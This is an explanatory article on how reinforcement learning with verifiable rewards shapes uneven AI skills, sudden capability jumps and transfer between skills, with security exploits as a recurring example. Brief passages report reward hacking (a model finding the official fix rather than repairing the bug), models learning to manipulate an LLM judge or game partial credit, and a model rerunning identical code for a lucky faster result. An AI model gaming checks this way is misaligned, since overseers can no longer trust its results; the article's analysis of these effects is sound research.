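# Uneven training targets and sudden capability jumps in AI systems

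## How AI models are trained and how their skills are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code by predicting what comes next. Companies train these models in stages, first on a large and varied collection of text and later on particular kinds of task. One skill may improve steadily from release to release, while another stays near zero for several releases and then becomes strong in the next. Such a jump matters most when the skill is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems.

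On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a programme that gave selected organisations its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defend their software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". On the same day Anthropic published a report on the model's abilities and risks, the *System Card* (2026), in which it judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's own research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The two statements are hard to reconcile because both kinds of work consist largely of reading, writing and testing code.

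Anthropic based the two statements on different kinds of evidence. For security, it could point to thousands of serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. For research, it relied on the judgement of one official, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and watched how they worked with the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company also published examples of the model failing. In one, the model made a program faster, as asked, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a faster result by chance.

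The two statements also use different comparisons, since one compares the model with people at a task and the other with people in a whole job. On research tasks with clear limits, such as speeding up a piece of low-level code, Mythos Preview passed the mark that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. So part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The rest is between work that a program can check and work that needs somebody's judgement, a division that also appears in how developers train models.

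### From predicting text to passing tests

Take a small bug. A program counts the days between two dates and gets the answer wrong whenever a leap day falls between them.

A model is first trained on code like this during pretraining. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the goal of this stage as making each next token (a word or piece of a word) as probable as possible, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, towards that goal. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Such data contains a lot of code that handles dates, along with complaints about it, so the model learns what leap-year handling usually looks like. But pretraining rewards likely text, and the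 likely continuation of a buggy file may be more buggy code.

The next stage, post-training, takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of a bug report followed by a good repair, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers that this second model scores highly. Either method can produce a repair that looks right, but in their basic form neither runs the program to check whether the repair works.

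In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks, and a program checks each attempt and rewards success. The tasks, the software they run in and the checker together make up an environment. For a leap-day bug in a software project, the environment would hold a copy of the project from before the repair, the tools for editing and running it, and a set of tests that fail until the bug is fixed. The model opens files, changes them and runs the program, and then the checker runs the tests. If five of 64 attempts pass, training adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in those five become more probable. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, the model learns nothing from the task, because no attempt did better than another.

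Training repeats this process over thousands of different bugs. The model gets better at repairing software in general, because the habits that help with one bug, such as reproducing the fault before editing, help with many others. It also gets better at whatever else satisfies the checker. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, repeatedly heard about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the work. A model might look up the official repair in a later version of the project. Tests also don't measure qualities they weren't written to check. One researcher pointed out that many repairs may pass, though some reflect much better engineering decisions than others.

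### Who chooses the tasks

The developer chooses the tasks a model is trained on, though it often buys them from others. Barber and Denain found four kinds of supplier: specialist start-ups, older firms that used to sell hand-labelled data, software companies that build environments around their own products, and the developers' own teams. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

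At those prices, developers choose tasks carefully. One founder told Barber and Denain that the leading companies "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Mathematics and coding came first because a program can easily check an answer or run a test. Coding has remained in demand because the market for it is huge. Interest in mathematics may be shrinking, which one founder attributed partly to mathematical skill carrying over less well to other work. The growth is in office work, such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases. This work is worth money, and a program can check it, for example by comparing a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy.

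A third consideration is usefulness in the developer's own research, though there is less public evidence for it. Barber and Denain give AI research as an example of a field where developers build environments themselves, partly because they already have the expertise. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments that include AI research tasks, one of which is to train a small language model as fast as possible. A developer that can automate its own experiments benefits from both the product and faster progress on its next model.

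Developers also build training tasks in-house to keep their priorities secret, so outsiders rarely know which tasks a particular model was trained on. Anthropic's summary of how it trained Mythos Preview has only one sentence on post-training, which describes the aim as an assistant that acts on the company's stated values but doesn't mention any kinds of task.

### Pass rates, benchmarks and time horizons

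Because the training is hidden, outsiders have to infer a model's skills from tests. The simplest measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A model can solve a task once and fail at it the next time, so testers often repeat each task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran each task ten times per model for most of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers often quote "pass@1", the chance of success on a single try.

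A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. CyberGym, which appears often in work on security, has 1,507 tasks drawn from real open-source software. When Anthropic let each model try every task once, Mythos Preview scored 83% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. On an older benchmark, Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. Cybench is saturated, meaning that a model twice as skilled would get the same score, and Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative enough about the best models. Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish between weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that two early models of very different ability would both score zero on a set of hard mathematics problems.

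The time horizon avoids some of this by measuring tasks in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The method goes in four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the model on the same tasks, currently six times each.
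3. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

By this measure, OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; the model usually finishes sooner. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it well. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be well above or below 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed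 on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this for a study of uneven skills. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and security, and a program can check whether they were completed successfully. They resemble the tasks that RLVR rewards. When METR judged models' work as a whole instead of by automatic checks, the models performed substantially worse. The test is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by May was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

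### One scale for many tests

A capabilities index tries to get round saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI, which publishes the best-known index, explains it by analogy with chess: players have ratings, and so do chess puzzles, and the gap between the two predicts whether the player will solve the puzzle. For a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$, Epoch AI uses this formula:

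$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in a model can therefore look gradual on one test and abrupt on another.

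A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to fit these values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between index scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

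The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is false but adopt for simplicity. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than this number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and lower on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two developers train for different things. The evidence does seem weak, since test scores don't show how a model was trained. Anyone looking for a capability jump still has to check the separate scores, because a rise in one skill may barely change an average over dozens of tests.

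An index also depends on having enough hard tests. Anthropic runs its own version on hundreds of benchmarks and found that most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

"Hacking skill" covers at least two abilities. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working method for making the software do something its owner forbids.

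Suppose a web browser has a flaw that lets a malformed page write data past the end of a block of memory. Someone who finds the flaw can prove it exists with a proof of concept, a page that reliably crashes the browser. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must also control what the browser writes and where, use that control to gain a general ability to read and change memory, get past the defences that isolate parts of the browser from each other, and finally run their own code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows that a bug is real or reachable, but doesn't establish whether anyone could use it to do harm.

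Most earlier benchmarks stopped at the proof of concept. CyberGym, for example, gives the model a rough description of a known flaw, which the model has to reproduce. A model could therefore do very well on the older tests and still be little use to an attacker. A newer test, ExploitBench, covers the whole path from flaw to complete attack in 16 steps, each with its own automatic check. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one.

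### Jagged skills

The common word for such an uneven profile is "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness as strong spikes of ability in some domains alongside continuing weakness in others. They trace the idea to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The word dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied professionals who used AI at work and found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it.

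Jaggedness is always relative to people. Morris and colleagues measure each skill in standard deviations above or below a human average and use the spread of the results as an index of jaggedness. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 above the average for human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so the profile became smoother because the weaker skill improved more. This shows that a spike need not last, but the example otherwise only illustrates the method, since two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

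Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gives a popular explanation for this jaggedness in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He wrote that models "spike" in ability near the domains where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) works there. Morris and colleagues are more tentative. They suggest that RLVR and fine-tuning may make models more jagged and that more or different pretraining data may make them less so, but they leave both effects to be measured.

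## How the training target decides which skills improve fastest

Karpathy's explanation of jagged skills is that models improve sharply at tasks where a program can check the answer. He leaves out a second condition, that the model must sometimes succeed at the task and sometimes fail. This condition follows from the arithmetic of a single training update.

### One training update

Most published RLVR methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced it in a project on mathematics and later used it to train DeepSeek-R1, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One update has four steps:

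1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, say 16 attempts at the leap-day bug. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in above-average attempts become more probable and the steps in below-average attempts less probable.

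The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, write it as:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. If one of the 16 attempts fixes the bug, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight attempts pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so a single success among many failures changes the model a lot.

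Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model wastes ten minutes reading the wrong file and then fixes the bug, the update makes both the wasted reading and the fix more likely. Over many attempts, the updates to wasted steps average out, because those steps also occur in failed attempts.

### When every attempt fails

A group in which all attempts fail or all pass has no effect on the model, because every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $G$ attempts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, which leaves:

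$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of a mixed group, 16 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 56% | 96% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

At very low success rates, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $G$ times $p$. A group of 64 is therefore about four times as likely to be mixed as a group of 16, but it also requires four times as many samples. If the success rate is exactly zero, no group size helps. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that task selection can't extract a signal from a task the model never solves, and can only move effort to tasks where a signal exists.

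*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups, meaning groups of attempts that include both passes and failures. This saves computation but also determines what the model practises. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that hard tasks rarely produce a mixed group, so they mostly drop out and training concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) defines that band as the range where at least 80% of groups are mixed, which with 16 attempts per group means success rates between about 10% and 90%.

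Some evidence suggests that the all-failed groups matter most. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across saved versions of a model, performance has a strong negative correlation (−0.86) with the share of problems with no correct attempt. But a weaker model fails more problems anyway, so the correlation would appear even if the lost training signal did no harm.

### Still for a long time, then fast

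The formula implies a feedback loop. Each success makes the next more likely, so mixed groups become more common and the model has more successes to learn from. This loop is very slow when the success rate is near zero.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed a sudden jump in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They took Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots, and rewrote it as a new programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a small open model called Qwen3-4B found no complete solution even with 128 attempts per puzzle, and training it with ordinary GRPO didn't help. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each test its program passed. Once this had raised the rate of complete solutions slightly above zero, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training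 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

Each step covered 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. The formula gives about one mixed group every 13 steps at a success rate of 0.01%, and about seven per step at 1%. Anyone who tested the model during those 450 steps would have recorded a score near zero, even though the amount it learned from each step grew many times over.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many successes a model needs before a skill starts improving quickly. They built a small world they fully controlled, where the model plays a game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work, so after two failures with the key, switching is more likely to work. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million example games and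 varied how often those games showed the player switching tools.

When the examples showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it through reinforcement learning. When the examples showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. In those runs, training made the switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key. Most runs learned the switch either for none of the nine test obstacles (138 of 210 runs) or for all nine (53 runs), and only 19 learned it for some.

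The researchers could predict which runs would take off by calculating, before training, the expected number of groups containing at least one success with the new action. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten took off. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. When given four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the skill that none of the 90 runs had learned.

The figure of 35 applies only to this game and this training method, and the largest of the models had 85 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. More generally, a skill can look unlearnable at one training budget and be learned completely at a few times that budget. What the model has already seen also matters, because pretraining supplies the first rare successes. The training target then determines which of these skills get enough practice to improve.

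A single problem going from unsolved to solved is much weaker evidence of a new skill than a whole family of problems changing together, as in the Manufactoria experiment. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a mathematics model on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and gave it 64 attempts at each when they tested it. In one stretch of training, about 120 problems went from no correct answer to at least one, but about 116 went the other way, which means many of these changes must be luck.

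### Ways over the barrier

A developer who wants a skill that the model almost never shows has several ways to get the first successes.

One method is to collect worked solutions, from people or from a stronger model, and train the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning begins. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove for a simplified model that this can work where rewards alone fail. When a task chains together more than a certain number of steps, a reward for the final answer gives almost no signal, whereas a worked example corrects every step. Other methods give the model the beginning of a correct solution and let it finish. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) connects excessive training on examples with a loss of variety in the model's attempts. Similar attempts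 tend to pass or fail together, and a group of attempts with identical results carries no signal. At the worst point of training, this was true of 85% of groups.

Partial credit is another way, and it got the Manufactoria model off zero. Jayadas and colleagues tested it more directly. They trained a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and changed only the reward. One version paid out only for an answer that matched the reference word for word. Two others gave credit for overlapping words. After equal training, the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of test questions, was:

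| Reward during training | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 9.2% |
| Exact match only | 27.1% |
| Partial credit | 30.5% |
| Partial credit, plus a minimum reward for correct format | 30.7% |

The strict reward did worst even on the measure it was designed to improve. Early in training, just under 5% of attempts matched exactly, so at most about a fifth of the five-attempt groups contained both matches and misses. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that this shortage of mixed groups caused the poor result, but they didn't record how many there were. They had three runs per reward, and one of the strict runs largely caught up with longer training. They also cite an experiment on larger models in which partial credit backfired because the models stopped giving a final answer. Partial credit is therefore useful early in training, but a model can learn to earn it without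 completing the task.

A third approach is to adjust the difficulty as the model improves. Multiplication experiments by Huang and colleagues show why a gradual range of tasks matters. A small open model trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it was trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With a mix of closely spaced lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, the model began improving rapidly on each length soon after the previous one. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, progress stopped for long periods and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

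Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) automated this adjustment in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration, that can generate endless problems at any difficulty. Once the model solves 90% of the problems at its current top level, the software adds a harder level. When they fixed the difficulty at an easy level, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero. When they fixed a very wide range of difficulties, only a small share of problems suited the model at any time.

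They then applied the new method to a small model whose developers had already trained it until it stopped improving. The model's average over six benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the old training raised it by only 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation. That comparison overstates the value of adaptive difficulty, because the new method also added hundreds of new kinds of problem. A fairer test compared fixed and adaptive difficulty on the same 256 environments, and adaptive difficulty still produced better results for all four models.

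Finally, a developer can try to use the failed attempts in training. Zhu and colleagues noticed that, on problems the model was about to solve, it was less certain near the start of its failed answers. They gave these failures a larger penalty, to push the model towards the alternatives it was already considering. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved about three more of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition (10 percentage points) and about two more of the 30 in the 2025 one (6.6 points).

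With enough effort, then, a developer can often get a skill off zero. Whether it will make the effort depends on the task.

### What makes a good training target

Apart from an occasional success to build on, a good target needs four things:

- a cheap and reliable checker
- many varied tasks
- quick feedback
- a developer who wants the result

The checker must be cheap because training uses it so often. The 450 slow steps in the Manufactoria experiment required about 346,000 checks. A program can run that many checks for very little money, but an expert who charged $50 per check would cost more than $17 million.

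The checker's reliability also matters. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates how random checker mistakes affect groups of eight correct attempts. If 2% of the checker's verdicts are wrong, 15% of these groups appear to contain both right and wrong answers. This rises to 34% of groups at a 5% error rate and 57% at 10%. In each affected group, training penalises at least one correct attempt. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors only slow a model's improvement, as long as the checker is more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them, as in reward hacking.

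A developer needs many tasks because the model stops learning from each one once it has mastered it. Zeng and colleagues found that training on varied tasks also helps the model with new kinds of task. Quick feedback matters because training steps run one after another. If each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, 450 steps would take more than eight years, even if the laboratory ran all the experiments in a step at once.

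Mathematics meets these criteria well, at least for problems with a single answer. Zeng and colleagues report that one collection of about 103,000 problems cost $138,000 and took 127,000 GPU hours. Excluding computing, that is little more than a dollar per problem, far less than a typical environment task costs. Proofs are harder to check unless the model writes them in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program verify each step.

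Progress in mathematics has been correspondingly fast. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath set of very hard problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the news outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. We can't tell from the scores how much of this improvement came from RLVR, since better pretraining and more computation during the test could also have contributed.

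Coding has extra advantages over mathematics because it is in greater demand and a program usually comes with many separate tests. A model can get partial credit for passing some of the tests without extra grading work, whereas grading the steps before a mathematical answer takes a lot of work. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good engineering, though. Exploit building can also be graded automatically, since a program can check whether an attack worked.

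Prose meets three of the four conditions. Writing tasks are plentiful, a model produces a page in seconds, and many customers want good writing. But no program can check whether an essay is good. Developers can ask another language model to judge it, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) is one attempt to turn writing into a task with a verifiable reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) warns that such judges are fragile. Changing the order of the options or the placement of the instructions can shift scores by as much as the reported improvements, and a model can learn to manipulate the judge.

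Some features of prose are easy to check, such as length or a required format. Models improve at these, but according to Tu and colleagues they tend to overfit to the few rules used in training. Zeng and colleagues list creative writing among the open problems for their method, partly because nobody knows how to set the difficulty of creative writing tasks. Prose can still improve through human feedback and pretraining, but it lacks the fast feedback loop that mathematics and coding have.

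### Did progress speed up?

If training targets matter this much, progress should have accelerated, mainly on the targeted skills, when developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily. They began in 2024 with the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve only to earlier AI models, used it to predict the scores of later ones, then added one more data point and repeated this. They judged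 the curves by how small their prediction errors were over the following six months.

Progress had clearly accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures. Overall, two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

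WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best, even though a program checks the answers on this test too. Unlike the other tests, it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this kind of work. If so, a skill improves faster when developers choose to train it, and having checkable answers is not enough. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

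The study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because developers also let models use much more computation per answer over the same few months. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers concentrated their efforts and where programs can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

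### How much of the gain is real

Some of the reported gains from RLVR come from how researchers test models. Tu and colleagues looked for three problems, mostly in small open models.

The first is an unequal number of tries, as when a report compares the trained model's results from many attempts per question with the original model's results from only one. Prompts and settings can differ as well. Tu and colleagues retested several published models under one standard procedure, averaging 32 single attempts at each question, and found that the published figures were unreliable but not uniformly inflated. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Open-RS3's score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3's fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. A few models scored slightly higher than their developers had reported, including one that rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

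The second problem is contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the test questions during training. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each question and asked them to continue. On MATH-500, an older benchmark, three Qwen models produced the right answer 58% to 60% of the time. On a 2025 competition, they did so only 0% to 3% of the time. A Llama model scored close to zero on both. Many RLVR experiments start from Qwen models, so gains on older mathematics tests may partly reflect memorization.

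The third problem is that trained models refuse less often. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's ordinary model left 480 unanswered, while its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models answered (34.6% versus 27.5%), but its accuracy on the extra questions it attempted was only modest. In a smaller pair of models, training cut unanswered questions from 2,492 to 63, while accuracy on the questions both answered stayed flat.

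Tu and colleagues still conclude that RLVR works in areas where programs can check the answers, and their corrections for test settings, at most 16 percentage points, are far too small to explain a rise like the one on FrontierMath. Several experiments they review found that the original model catches up with the trained one if both get enough attempts, which suggests that RLVR mostly makes models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. The Manufactoria result is different, because the original model failed with 128 attempts per puzzle and the trained one solved nearly all the puzzles. That result took partial credit and hundreds of training steps with almost no visible progress.

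## How far training in one skill improves others

Training on one skill can improve another that nobody targeted. For example, a model that learns to reproduce a bug before fixing it also practises a skill attackers need, because they have to reproduce a crash before exploiting it. A dangerous skill could therefore improve quickly even if no developer trained for it.

### A weighted sum

A simple model treats each skill's rate of gain as a weighted sum of the effort a developer spends on all skills:

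$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, e_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the rate of gain in skill $i$, $e_j$ is the effort spent on skill $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the transfer weight, the gain in skill $i$ from one unit of effort on skill $j$. Suppose a developer spends 8 units of effort on coding, 2 on mathematics, and none on exploits or prose. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Skill | Weight of coding effort | Weight of mathematics effort | Rate of gain |
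|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Exploits | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Prose | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Exploits gain 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2, and prose gains 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0. Although the developer trains mathematics directly, exploits improve almost as fast because they are similar to coding, which gets most of the effort.

The model assumes that the weights stay fixed during training and that the order of training doesn't matter. Experiments contradict both assumptions, but the weights are still useful for comparing results.

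### Measuring the weights

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured 16 of these weights. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model straight from pretraining. They trained separate copies on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, then tested every copy in all four fields. The logic problems concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The gains, in percentage points, were:

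| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

A rough weight for transfer from one field to another is the gain in the second field from training on the first, divided by the gain from training on the second field itself. The weight is about 0.9 from logic to mathematics but only about 0.1 from mathematics to logic, so transfer can be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

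The mathematics column probably overstates the transfer. These models began at 36% to 42% on the MATH-500 test, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same untrained model at 71.6%. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to put its answer in the format the checker requires, and almost any RLVR training will fix that. This effect can be large. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a small model to find counterexamples raised its MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%, but its GSM8K score only from 83% to 88%. The five-point gain is the better estimate of improved reasoning because the model already formatted its GSM8K answers correctly before the training.

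The order of training also mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on science, it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. The later mathematics training lowered the science score by about 13 points compared with science training alone. Mixing fields in a single run avoided some of these losses. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95% on logic, compared with 88% for one trained on logic alone.

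Training on coding may improve other skills less than training on mathematics does. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models learned to choose the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing code, but training on code helped little with mathematics. The researchers suggest that software tests give a noisier signal than mathematical checks, since a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. If that is right, better tests would increase the transfer from coding to other skills.

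### Training on conversation

Comparisons of RLVR with reinforcement learning from human feedback usually change both the tasks and the source of the reward. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same algorithm, with 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly scientific), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference or from a reward model that predicted how much people would like the whole response.

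| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
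| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Another language model compared the model's answers with a reference model's. The conversation score is the share of these comparisons that the model won, corrected for answer length.

Chat training improved mathematics and coding about as much as RLVR on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Mathematics training was slightly better only on the hardest problems. RLVR also improved conversation, but the score levelled off at about half of what chat training reached. More data didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B scored only 30.3%, although its developers had trained it on 46 times as many checkable questions. A high conversation score required both open-ended prompts and a reward model.

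Better formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics. On MATH-500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while the share with correct reasoning but bad formatting was under 2% from the start.

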